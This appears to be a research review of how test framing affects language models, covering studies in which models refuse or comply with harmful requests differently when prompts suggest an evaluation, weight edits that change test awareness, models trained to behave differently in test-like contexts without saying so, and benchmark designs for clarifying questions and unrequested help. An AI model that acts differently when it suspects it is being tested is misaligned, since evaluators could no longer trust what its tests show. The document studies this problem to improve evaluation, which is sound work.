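Comparing two frames can't show which one changed the behaviour. If a model refuses more requests in a test than in deployment, mentioning a test may have made it more cautious, or mentioning a real user may have made it more willing. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a protocol that addresses this and two other alternative explanations.

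The protocol starts with a set of requests. The researchers write two paraphrases of each request and combine each paraphrase with three frames, which describe the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request (the neutral frame). All three frames appear in the same part of the prompt with identical surrounding text, so the model has no reason to give one frame more authority than another.

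The model answers each of the six prompts seven times, once at a setting that removes randomness and six times with some randomness. A judge then classifies the responses without seeing the frame. For any outcome, such as refusal, and any two frames, Burnat and Davidson calculate:

within-item contrast = average over the two paraphrases of (rate under frame 1 − rate under frame 2)

Suppose a model refuses one paraphrase of an item five times out of seven under the evaluation frame and four times out of seven under the neutral frame. For the other paraphrase, it refuses six times and four times. The differences are one-seventh and two-sevenths, so the average contrast for this item is about 21 percentage points. Each item is compared with itself under the two frames, so differences in how dangerous the items are can't create a contrast by themselves.

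Burnat and Davidson build three falsification checks into the design:

- **Paraphrase control.** The effect of changing the frame should be larger, or more consistent in direction, than the effect of changing the paraphrase. Otherwise, ordinary sensitivity to wording could account for it.
- **Low-contamination items.** The researchers score each item for how familiar it is likely to be from the model's training text. If the effect vanishes among the least familiar items, the model may simply be recognising a published test.
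- **Neutral frame.** Comparing both of the other frames with the neutral one shows whether the evaluation frame or the deployment frame changed the behaviour.

Burnat and Davidson claim only to measure a change in behaviour. Even a model that passed all three checks would not have shown an intention to deceive.

They tried the protocol on 20 items, ranging from requests for malware to a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. This gave 840 responses for each of six models. Five had been trained as assistants, while the sixth, OLMo-3 base, was an earlier version of one of them. The table gives the contrasts for refusals, in percentage points. Some of the figures in the first column are sums of those in the other two.

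| Model | Evaluation − neutral | Deployment − neutral | Evaluation − deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Instruct (7B) | +11.8 | +7.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo-3 base (7B) | 0.0 | +10.7 | −10.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (24B) | −3.6 | +11.4 | −15.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | −3.2 | +5.7 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.0 | +24.6 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.2 | +3.9 | −7.1 |

Five of the six models refused less often under the evaluation frame than under the deployment frame. The gap was clear for Mistral, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3 base, borderline for Phi, and not significant for Llama-3.1-70B. OLMo-3-Instruct refused more often under the evaluation frame than under the deployment frame, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Its increase over the neutral frame was significant (p = 0.007).

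For every model except OLMo-3-Instruct, more than half of the gap between evaluation and deployment came from the deployment frame. These models behaved almost the same as under the neutral frame when the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation, but most became more cautious when it mentioned a live user. Without the neutral frame, an evaluator might have concluded that the models became less cautious in tests.

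Harmful compliance, in which the model provides the dangerous help, showed roughly the reverse pattern. Under the evaluation frame, OLMo-3-Instruct complied 3.6 points less often than under the deployment frame, and it did not comply more often on any of the 20 items. Mistral, Phi and Llama-3.1-8B complied between 9 and 18 points more often under the evaluation frame, and Llama-3.1-70B showed no difference.

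The contrast between OLMo-3-Instruct and its base version suggests that assistant training changed how the model responds to the evaluation frame. Burnat and Davidson suspect that the training data contained many refusals of test-like requests, but they did not examine the data.

These results are best treated as a trial of the method, for several reasons. Burnat and Davidson postponed the tests based on paraphrases and on familiarity, so only one of the three checks, the neutral frame, has been run so far. The evaluation frame also mentions safety, and the models may have responded to that word instead of to the idea of a test. The data for OLMo-3-Instruct are also odd. The judge's definition of a refusal included blank responses, and about half of OLMo-3-Instruct's outputs on the riskier items were blank. In more than a third of its responses, the model continued the prompt as if filling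 in a template. One item accounted for 29 of its 48 harmful responses.

The differences between models also depended on the judge. The first judge scored whether the response had helped with the harmful task. When Burnat and Davidson rescored everything with Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe material in text, only Llama-3.1-8B still differed significantly from OLMo-3-Instruct in how it responded to the evaluation frame. Llama Guard sometimes marked a refusal as unsafe because it named the dangerous subject. The first judge's criterion is closer to what an evaluator would want to measure, but a result that changes this much with the judge should be tested on more than 20 items.

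### Changing awareness inside the model

A prompt can also imply a test without mentioning one. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) gave three models 150 tasks that involved forging documents with a simple software tool. Each task had one version with a real institution, such as Stanford University, and one with an obviously invented name, such as "Test University". QwQ-32B complied with 36.2% of the real versions and 69.7% of the invented ones, and the other two models also complied more often with the invented versions. The difference may have little to do with evaluation, since a forged transcript is less harmful when the university doesn't exist.

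Abdelnabi and Salem therefore changed the models instead of the prompts. They collected passages in which a model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and trained a probe to distinguish these passages from others. They then edited the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to strengthen or weaken whatever the probe had picked up. This resembles the steering that Heidari and colleagues used, but it alters the model permanently. The edits changed the reasoning as intended. On one set of harmful requests, QwQ-32B mentioned a test in 22.9% of cases before any edit, in 54.7% after the strengthening edit and in none after the weakening edit.

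The effect on behaviour varied between models. The table shows how often each one carried out the harmful task when the institution was real.

| Model | Unmodified | Edited towards test awareness | Edited away from test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

In two of the models, compliance rose and fell with awareness of being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a model may try to please the examiner, or may disregard consequences it considers imaginary. By contrast, Qwen3-32B complied twice as often after the edit that reduced its awareness.

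Another explanation for Qwen3-32B's results is that editing its weights damaged its tendency to refuse. Its compliance rose after both edits, and the edit away from awareness could be several times stronger than the one towards it. Testing equally strong edits in random directions would help rule this out. The edits also did not significantly change compliance on two other sets of harmful requests, where an LLM judge scored the responses. Abdelnabi and Salem think the judge may have missed partial compliance. This is plausible, but the forgery tasks are still the only evidence for the effect.

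### Does it matter whether the model mentions the test?

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes includes a remark such as "the user may be testing me". Researchers call this *verbalised evaluation awareness*. If such remarks change the answer, an evaluator could estimate the effect of awareness by comparing responses with and without them.

*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, almost all the models tested showed much less bias and more often said they were being tested. Responses that mentioned a test were also somewhat less biased than those that didn't. However, the added sentence could have reduced the bias and prompted the remarks independently, without the remarks affecting the answers.

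Aranguri and Bloom argue in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026) that models' remarks about being tested matter. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, they found that newer open-weight models voice this awareness more often. Heidari and colleagues add that voiced awareness went along with safer behaviour across models, and that in one model, Kimi K2.5, it caused more refusals on a set of prompts called FORTRESS.

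Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) came close to the opposite conclusion. According to Heidari and colleagues, the study drew on reasoning that open-weight models had produced themselves and on reasoning that began with text the researchers had supplied. In both cases, voicing awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly describes the effect of adding or removing remarks about being tested as small at most.

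These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small effect across several models is compatible with a larger one in Kimi K2.5, especially when the outcome is refusal. A model may be nearly undecided about a borderline request, so one more consideration can change whether it answers. Schoen and colleagues, working with different models, also found that adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Voiced awareness can therefore probably affect behaviour, but these findings don't establish that it does in any particular model or test.

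The content of the remark may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes remarks in a model's reasoning that treat a prompt as a test of its abilities from those that treat it as a test of its boundaries. On the FORTRESS prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it wrote the first kind. An experiment that added both kinds could find little overall effect because their opposite effects offset each other. But the figure is a correlation, and the requests that make a model suspect a test of its boundaries may be ones it would refuse anyway.

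A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning that it is being tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in test-like contexts. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The gap in type hint use between test-like and ordinary contexts was still 7.0% for one model and 65.3% for another. Because the researchers had trained this behaviour into the models, the experiment shows that it can happen but does not measure how common it is.

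Jonnalagadda (2026) looked for something similar in models without such training. His draft report covers 32,170 responses, some with a system prompt that explicitly framed the task as an evaluation. In a summary of the results, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, he concludes that the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusal more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested. An evaluator who found no mention of a test in the transcripts would therefore still need to run the task under another frame.

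### From refusals to helpfulness

Most of these experiments bear only indirectly on helpfulness. Refusing a reasonable request makes an assistant less helpful, but Abdelnabi and Salem used harmful requests, which an assistant should usually refuse. Burnat and Davidson did include harmless requests, such as converting a recipe to metric units, but combined them with the dangerous ones in their main results. An increase in refusals on the combined set could mean that the assistant got better at refusing dangerous requests, such as those for malware, or that it refused more of the harmless ones.

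The arithmetic results of Ahmed and colleagues come closer to measuring helpfulness, because a correct answer is usually more useful than a wrong one. They suggest that a test-like prompt has a small benefit at most. The same experiments also suggest that such a prompt could make an assistant less helpful. The model refused 2 of the 19 code repairs under the test-like prompt and none under the ordinary one, and its longer answers would annoy anyone who wanted a single number. Longer answers could still raise the score if the judge preferred them.

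None of these studies measured spontaneous helpfulness. To test it with the landlord email, researchers could send the same request for a grammar check under an evaluation frame, a deployment frame and a neutral frame, and count how often the assistant mentions that June has 30 days. Simply telling the assistant that it is being tested might have little effect, because this doesn't hint that the evaluator is looking for factual corrections. It could even make the assistant keep more strictly to the grammar, if training had taught it that tests reward doing exactly what the prompt asks.

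## How much does an explicit request raise measured helpfulness?

An evaluator can tell an assistant about a test and leave it to work out what behaviour is wanted, or can ask for the behaviour directly, for example by adding "ask me if anything is unclear" to the prompt. A direct request can change how often the assistant does what was asked by tens of percentage points. It had much less effect on whether the user got a better result, though few experiments have measured this.

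Most of the evidence concerns clarifying questions, which an assistant asks when a request leaves out information it needs. They are convenient to study because an evaluator can remove a detail from a task and count how often the assistant asks for it.

### What each score measures

A spontaneous score measures an assistant's default behavior, while a prompted score shows what it can do when asked. Even the prompted score is only a lower bound on ability, because a better-worded request might raise it.

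Suppose two assistants each handle the same 100 restaurant bookings, and every user has forgotten to give the number of diners. The table shows how often each assistant asks for it.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| User adds "ask me about anything unclear" | 80 | 80 |
| User adds nothing | 60 | 20 |
| Prompting gap | 20 | 60 |

The assistants are equal on the prompted rate, but A is 40 points ahead on the spontaneous rate, so an evaluator's conclusion depends on which rate they report. A booking company that already tells its assistant to check details could choose either. People using a chat window without that instruction would get the wrong table much more often from B.

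The ranking could change again if the evaluator added 100 bookings with nothing missing. Suppose A asks an unnecessary question in 50 of those and B in 5. Most of A's questions would then come from a habit of asking regardless of what the user wrote. The missing detail would account for only 10 of A's questions (60 − 50) but 15 of B's (20 − 5).

### Recognising a gap without acting on it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared whether models recognise ambiguous questions with how they respond to them. The questions were ambiguous, unambiguous, or rewritten to remove an ambiguity. In one setting the models responded as usual, and a judge model classed each response as a direct answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In another, the models had to judge whether the question was ambiguous. They often recognised ambiguity when asked about it, but in ordinary use they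 overwhelmingly answered without asking for clarification. Supplying relevant documents made them even less likely to ask.

Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous also suggests that it might be. The unambiguous questions help check for this effect, because a model that always answered yes would get them wrong. The comparison still doesn't quite measure a prompting gap, since judging that a question is ambiguous is a different task from asking the user what they meant.

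A similar gap appeared earlier in tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. *SimpleToM* (2024) used short everyday stories in which one person lacks some information. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The explicit question would be whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, and the applied questions would be what the shopper will do next and whether that is reasonable. The leading models of the time did far better on explicit questions than on applied ones, and their results varied greatly between types of story.

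Those models are now old, so the result is mainly useful as a warning about test design. An assistant might correctly report, when asked, that the tenant doesn't know June has 30 days, and still return the email without mentioning it. However, *SimpleToM* doesn't measure unrequested help, because its applied questions were also explicit.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in recorded dialogues and found that people rarely asked about an ambiguous reference directly. They usually acted on a guess, and some of the ambiguities caused confusion later in the conversation. The models sometimes asked where people had not. A test that requires a question after every ambiguity is therefore stricter than ordinary human practice, although the later confusion suggests that guessing has drawbacks.

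### When users ask to check first

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested *computer-use agents*, assistants that carry out tasks in a web browser. It used 74 tasks from existing benchmarks. In 38 of them the agent had to find information on live websites, and in the other 36 it had to take an action, such as sending an offer, on a copy of a real site. A simulated user received the full instruction and a profile, for example of a retired person on a low income, and wrote the request in that person's words. The agent saw only this request but could ask up to five questions, which the simulated user answered in character. Nine models each attempted every task five times, once with the original instruction and once for each of four simulated users.

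On action tasks, the agents asked a question in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review something first, and in 16% of runs where the user told them to act. There are several reasons not to report this 62-point difference as a prompting gap.

Li and colleagues let each simulated user decide what to write rather than assigning the two kinds of request at random. Some types of user asked for a draft or a review much more often than others, so the two groups of runs probably differ in their users and tasks as well as in the request. Difficulty may also account for part of the difference, because agents asked somewhat more often on tasks they failed even with the original instruction.

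The two percentages also count different behaviours. Agents in the first group mostly asked for confirmation, as a user who wants to review something has requested. A question such as "shall I send this?" doesn't fill in a missing detail. A user who says "go ahead and book it" has given the agent a reason not to ask, so 16% may be lower than the rate under a neutral request. A cleaner experiment would keep each request the same and add "ask me about anything unclear" to a random half.

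The information tasks are more revealing because agents had less reason to ask for approval. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Information, original instruction | Information, simulated user's request | Action, original instruction | Action, simulated user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.1 | 23.0 | 25.0 | 53.5 |
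| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 27.8 | 49.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 25.0 | 40.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 22.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0 | 3.3 | 13.9 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.6 | 2.0 | 16.7 | 31.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 |

Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of information runs with simulated users, even though those users often left requirements out. GPT-6 Astra may be less attentive than its rate suggests, because it asked almost as often with the original instruction as with the simulated users' looser requests (first two columns), which is the pattern of assistant A. Each model had only 38 runs with original instructions on these tasks, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

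The content of the questions also gives little reason to count asking them as helpful. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

### Asking, assuming or giving no sign

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, seem to ask even less. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) made the questions in three benchmarks less specific by removing limits on scope (such as a period or place), replacing technical terms with vaguer ones, or removing the user's stated preferences about the answer. The most severe version combined all three changes. Nothing in the system prompt suggested that the question might be incomplete.

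Wen and colleagues used a model to sort the responses into three groups: those that asked the user for clarification instead of answering, those that stated an assumption and went ahead, and those that answered without any sign of having noticed a problem. The model's labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The table gives the results for the most severe version, as ranges across the three benchmarks.

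| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Gave no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Labelling the last group "unaware" goes beyond the evidence. Su and Cardie's models also answered without comment, yet many recognised the ambiguity when asked. Wen and colleagues would have needed a version that prompted the research agents to look for missing information to find out whether they could do the same. Without one, the study measures only spontaneous behaviour and can't be used to calculate a prompting gap.

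Some of the altered questions also give an agent no obvious reason to ask for clarification. One original question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. With the tonsillectomy removed, it was still a sensible question about the drug and bleeding in general. The agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 because the judge still used the criteria for the original question. That answer would be much less useful to someone who meant tonsillectomies, but few human experts would have asked for clarification either.

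In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more points than those that gave no sign. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may state assumptions mainly when a question is especially unclear, in which case stating the assumption would not have caused the loss. The scores also measure only whether the report met the original need. They leave out the benefit to a user who spots a misunderstanding in the stated assumption and corrects it.

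### Do more questions lead to better results?

Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra with the same opening requests but required it to ask at least one question before acting. This comparison is much cleaner than the one between 78% and 16%, because only the rule changed. The share of runs with a question rose from 38% to 100% for the simulated users' requests. Average task completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change that could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.042 to +0.018).

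Counting questions would have shown a 62-point gain in proactive behaviour, but the user would have received roughly the same result after a longer wait, because the agent took 9.5 more steps per run on average. On information tasks, the extra questions did not increase the share of requirements revealed to the agent.

On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, the completion rate fell from 0.583 to 0.472 when the agent had to ask a question. The agent failed five tasks it had previously completed and completed one it had previously failed. In all five failures, the simulated user answered with a constraint that was not in the instruction, such as a year for which the site had no data, and the agent followed it. The experiment may therefore understate the value of asking a real person. It also used a single model, and forcing a question in every conversation is cruder than requesting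 one when something is unclear.

Counting questions treats them all as equally useful, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, avoid by measuring the value of each question separately. They start from one point in a conversation and let the agent continue from there several times with the question and several times without it:

value of a question = average result after asking − average result after proceeding

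In their example, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but could not affect the choice, whereas asking when the user has to arrive could decide it. A question can also have negative value, for example if the agent misuses the answer.

*CLEAT* also compares an ordinary prompt with a "proactive" one, using the small model Qwen3-4B on ten sets of tasks. The proactive prompt scored higher on nine of them. The largest gain was 6.6 percentage points, on customer-service tasks for a retailer, and the smallest was 0.3, on travel planning. But a general-purpose prompt that had the model alternate between reasoning and actions beat the proactive prompt on six of the ten sets and tied on another. Some of the benefit may therefore come from extra reasoning, which any elaborate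 prompt can encourage.

The strength of the request may matter too. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly the prompt encouraged a coding agent to ask questions. Testing several levels of encouragement is more informative than testing one, especially if the agent also receives complete instructions at each level. If stronger encouragement adds as many questions on complete tasks as on incomplete ones, the agent is asking more questions without getting better at spotting missing information.

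A question can also come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, had a simulated user volunteer the missing detail at a set point in the task, so that they could measure the benefit of the information separately from the agent's willingness to ask. When the detail concerned the goal of a tool-use task, agents that never received it had a 0.40 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The chance rose to 0.78 if the detail arrived a tenth of the way through, close to the 0.80 that agents achieved with complete instructions. By 70% of the way through, the detail no longer helped.

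The researchers then gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each in 100 sessions of simulated office work based on seven tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. If the tool-use timing results apply here, that was too late to recover most of the benefit, but they may not apply, because they come from a different benchmark and from small groups of tasks. All three models are also older than those Li and colleagues tested, though the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was just as unlikely to ask on information tasks.

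### When real users make the request

Many real users write "ask me if you need anything else". For them, as for the company that tells its assistant to flag mistakes, the prompted score is the right forecast, so it might be wrong to treat the request as a source of inflation in their case.

This is a good objection to the idea that only spontaneous help is genuine. It doesn't justify reporting a prompted score for everyone. If a share *s* of users make the request, the average rate across all users is:

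overall rate = *s* × prompted rate + (1 − *s*) × spontaneous rate

With the restaurant assistants, if 25% of users request questions, A will ask them in 65% of bookings and B in 35%. If 90% of users do, the rates are 78% and 74%, and the choice between the assistants hardly matters. The evaluator therefore needs to know what users actually write, and should test with a request they might make. An instruction to check whether the user has given the number of diners would produce an excellent score, but almost no users would write that instruction.

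People who make the request often have different needs from those who don't, but the formula assumes their needs are the same. A tenant who adds "tell me if anything else looks wrong" already suspects that the email contains a mistake. A tenant who is sure that June has 31 days has no reason to add it, and would benefit more from an unrequested correction. Averaging over all users can hide a failure that mostly affects people who did not know what to ask for.

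Conversation logs collected by Wen and colleagues suggest that people sometimes find out what they should have specified only after reading an unsatisfactory answer. Three junior researchers used a research agent for their own work over two weeks and reworded any question that it answered poorly. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version of the question contained information that the first had lacked. The sample is small and includes only questions that went badly at first, so it can't show how common the problem is. A score measured with an explicit request can't show how well an assistant serves people before they know what to ask for, which is why benchmarks such as ProactBench test for unrequested help.

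### When the test hides an ability

A test can also make an assistant look less helpful than it is. In their code-repair task, Ahmed and colleagues told the model to return only the corrected program, so a model that noticed a second problem outside the code had nowhere to report it. Similarly, an assistant that must return only the corrected email can't tell the tenant about the date without breaking an instruction.

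The research agents in Wen and colleagues' study had tools for searching and reading but no separate tool for asking the user, so an agent had to give up on writing the report to ask a question. This design may partly explain the low asking rates, since an agent might ask more readily if it could get an answer and continue.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that how often models ask for clarification can depend on the *harness*, the program that assembles a model's context and runs its tools. They ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Averaged over the incomplete versions, the models asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. An evaluator who had used only one harness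 might have attributed the rate they measured to the models.

Nobody answered the questions in *AM-BENCH*, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left the task unfinished. Huang, Li and colleagues estimated what answers might have been worth by giving each run in which the agent asked the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − *C*) × observed success + *C* × success with complete instructions

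*C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. When the goal was missing, average success rose from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%. The estimate assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent uses it properly. Li and colleagues give reason to doubt the second assumption. On information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked about an omitted requirement 33 times but then met it in only 10 cases.

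When the instructions stated the constraints, such as a ban on reading a certain file, the agents followed them in 98.7% of runs. When the instructions left them out, the agents completed 77.5% of runs and broke a rule in every completed run. This doesn't show that the agents were careless. Some of the rules might have been guessable, but a person who had never heard of a rule might have broken it too.

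Scoring can also penalise an agent for doing what the user asked. In *PersonaCUABench*, some users wanted only a draft, or wanted to see a price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped as requested, and the automatic check recorded a failure because nothing had been sent. Such stops account for 138 of the 343 action runs that scored below the original request. In 62% of them, the simulated users considered the task done before they saw that the site was unchanged.

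A low prompted score therefore has at least two possible explanations, and an evaluator can often tell them apart by changing the format. If the assistant points out the wrong date once it has room for a note below the email, the first format had prevented it from showing this ability. If it still doesn't mention the error, the evaluator can ask how many days June has. A wrong answer would suggest that the assistant lacks the knowledge, while a correct one would leave open why it didn't use what it knew.

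## How do benchmarks test for help that nobody asked for?

To test for unrequested help, an evaluator has to create a need, leave it unstated and check whether the assistant meets it. What the user has written must be enough for a good assistant to notice the need, but the prompt must not reveal that the evaluator is testing for this. ProactBench comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. Two other benchmarks, PROBE and ProAgentBench, give the model more information about its task, so the help they measure is partly requested.

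### How ProactBench hides its purpose

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant acts on needs that the user has implied but not stated. Each test is a conversation of up to ten turns between an assistant and a simulated user. Another model, called the Planner, decides what the simulated user reveals and when.

The Planner works from a scenario in which the user has a hidden goal. In one, a shop worker asks for help turning eight weeks of figures on cash, voided sales and waste into a one-page summary. The worker's goal is to prepare for a meeting where they want to ask the store manager for more responsibility. The simulated user mentions in passing that the manager has arranged a 15-minute one-on-one, that the worker keeps weekly notes on problems solved at the till, and that several shifts went smoothly without a manager's help. Each fact is unremarkable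 alone, but together they suggest what the summary is for.

Each participant sees only part of the set-up.

| Role | What it does | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Chooses the next clue, decides which answers to score and writes the rubric | The user's background, the scenario and the conversation, but not the user's style of speaking |
| Simulated user | Writes the messages | The user's background and style of speaking, and the Planner's instructions |
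| Assistant | Answers | The conversation only |
| Judge | Scores the answer | The conversation, the rubric and the answer, but not the user's background or style |

An assistant that saw the rubric could tailor its answer to it. A judge that knew the user's assigned style might reward an answer for matching it in tone. The Planner also releases at most one main clue per message, because if the user disclosed everything at once, the test would become a search through a list of facts.

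When the Planner selects the assistant's next answer for scoring, it must write the criteria for a pass, partial credit and a fail before the assistant answers, using only what the user has revealed so far. This prevents it from adjusting the criteria to suit the answer. The judge must then quote the words in the answer that justify its score.

Harfi and colleagues call each scored moment a *trigger* and distinguish three types by when they occur.

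| Type | Usual turns | What a pass requires |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 1–3 | Inferring an unstated need from one clue |
| Critical | 4–7 | Combining two or more clues into a new conclusion |
| Recovery | 8–10 | Adding something useful for the user's next step, based on an earlier detail, after the user has said that the task is finished |

An assistant gets no credit for carrying out an obvious instruction well, or for asking about something the user has already mentioned. Generic offers such as "let me know if you need anything else" always fail, because otherwise a model could gain marks by ending every answer with the same sentence. Advice that would suit anyone, such as reminding a traveller to check the weather, also fails.

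To compare models fairly, Harfi and colleagues generated all the conversations once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. Every other model receives the same conversation up to a trigger and writes only the next answer. The drawback is that each model has to continue another assistant's conversation, and a more forthcoming assistant might have met the need several turns earlier. Harfi and colleagues regenerated 20 of the conversations with GPT-5.5 as the assistant to see how much this mattered. The overall ranking of 11 models stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.80), but the ranking on recovery triggers was less stable (0.59).

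The design gives the assistant no explicit cues, but the conversations may still look like a test. Real users also mention incidental details, but probably not one in every message. A model trained on many such conversations might learn that stray details are included on purpose. Harfi and colleagues don't report whether any model recognized the conversations as a possible test.

### An example with a hatchback

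In one conversation, a simulated user assigned a terse, precise style is preparing an art installation that includes a projector. By turn 8, the submission text is final, and the user says they will send it that night and load the hatchback after work.

The message contains no question and the user's original task is over, so the message is a recovery trigger. Under the rubric, the car is the opening for further help, because someone about to load equipment could use a packing list.

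The judge passed GPT-5.5's answer, which suggested packing the car that night and gave a checklist that included the projector and its power cable, a tripod with its mounting plate, an extension cord, gaffer tape and a backup copy of the file. The judge failed Qwen3.5-397B's answer, which called the plan solid, said the tripod arrangement would save trouble and fit in the hatchback, wished the user luck and offered to help if anything changed.

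Unlike a stock farewell, Qwen's answer referred to details from the conversation, but it gave the user nothing new to do. ProactBench requires an answer both to connect to something the user said and to suggest something beyond it.

### Most models stop when the user does

The published set has 198 conversations with 624 triggers (201 emergent, 232 critical and 191 recovery). Harfi and colleagues tested 16 models in April 2026. The table gives the percentage pass rates for eight of them.

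| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1 | 58.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9 | 63.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 18.5 | 8.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The highest pass rate on recovery triggers was 37.2% (95% confidence interval 30.4% to 44.0%). Only one other model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed more than 20% of them. Fifteen of the 16 models had their lowest pass rate on recovery triggers, and the exception, Qwen2.5-7B, did about equally badly on critical triggers. The drop is more surprising because Harfi and colleagues set a more lenient passing standard for recovery than for the other two types.

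General ability predicts recovery poorly. Across the 16 models, scores on six standard benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.80 with emergent pass rates and 0.86 with critical pass rates, but only 0.51 with recovery pass rates. The recovery estimate is imprecise because the sample is small (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.71), but comparisons between individual models support the finding. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench but passed only a fifth as many recovery triggers, about the same share as the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

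### A default or a limit of ability?

Harfi and colleagues conclude that models' poor results on recovery reflect their default behavior, and that the models could do better. As with clarifying questions, an explicit request could bring out only an ability that a model already has but doesn't use by default.

Harfi and colleagues' main evidence is a study with human raters. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer all 191 recovery triggers again, this time with the rubric for each trigger in its system prompt. Eight people recruited through Prolific then compared new answers with those from the original conversations, without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the answer written with the rubric in 80% of 144 comparisons, leaving out two ties. One rater, who spent a median of 20 seconds on each pair, usually preferred the original answer. Without that person's ratings, the figure rises to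 89.5%.

The raters preferred the new answers, but Harfi and colleagues report no pass rate for them. The preference can't stand in for a pass rate, because raters still preferred the new answer in 70% of comparisons where the original had already passed. They must have been responding to something besides the difference between a pass and a fail. One possibility is length, which the study did not hold constant (a packing list, for example, is longer than a farewell).

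The wording of the question may also have affected the ratings. Raters had to choose which response was "more helpful and proactive" or say that the two were about the same, so they could not record that an answer was more proactive but less helpful. They could also tell from the wording which quality the researchers cared about, a cue that Orne called a demand characteristic. A neutral question, such as which answer they would rather receive, would have avoided this.

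A rubric can also give away the answer, which is a more serious problem for the claim about ability. The rubric for the art installation links the hatchback to a packing list, a connection the assistant is supposed to make unaided. Other rubrics seem similarly specific. In a separate analysis of whether models forget early clues, Harfi and colleagues found that the pass criteria for about 87% of recovery triggers shared at least two meaningful words with an earlier message or a planned clue. They argue correctly that the rubric adds no new facts, but a model can still learn from it which of the old facts matter.

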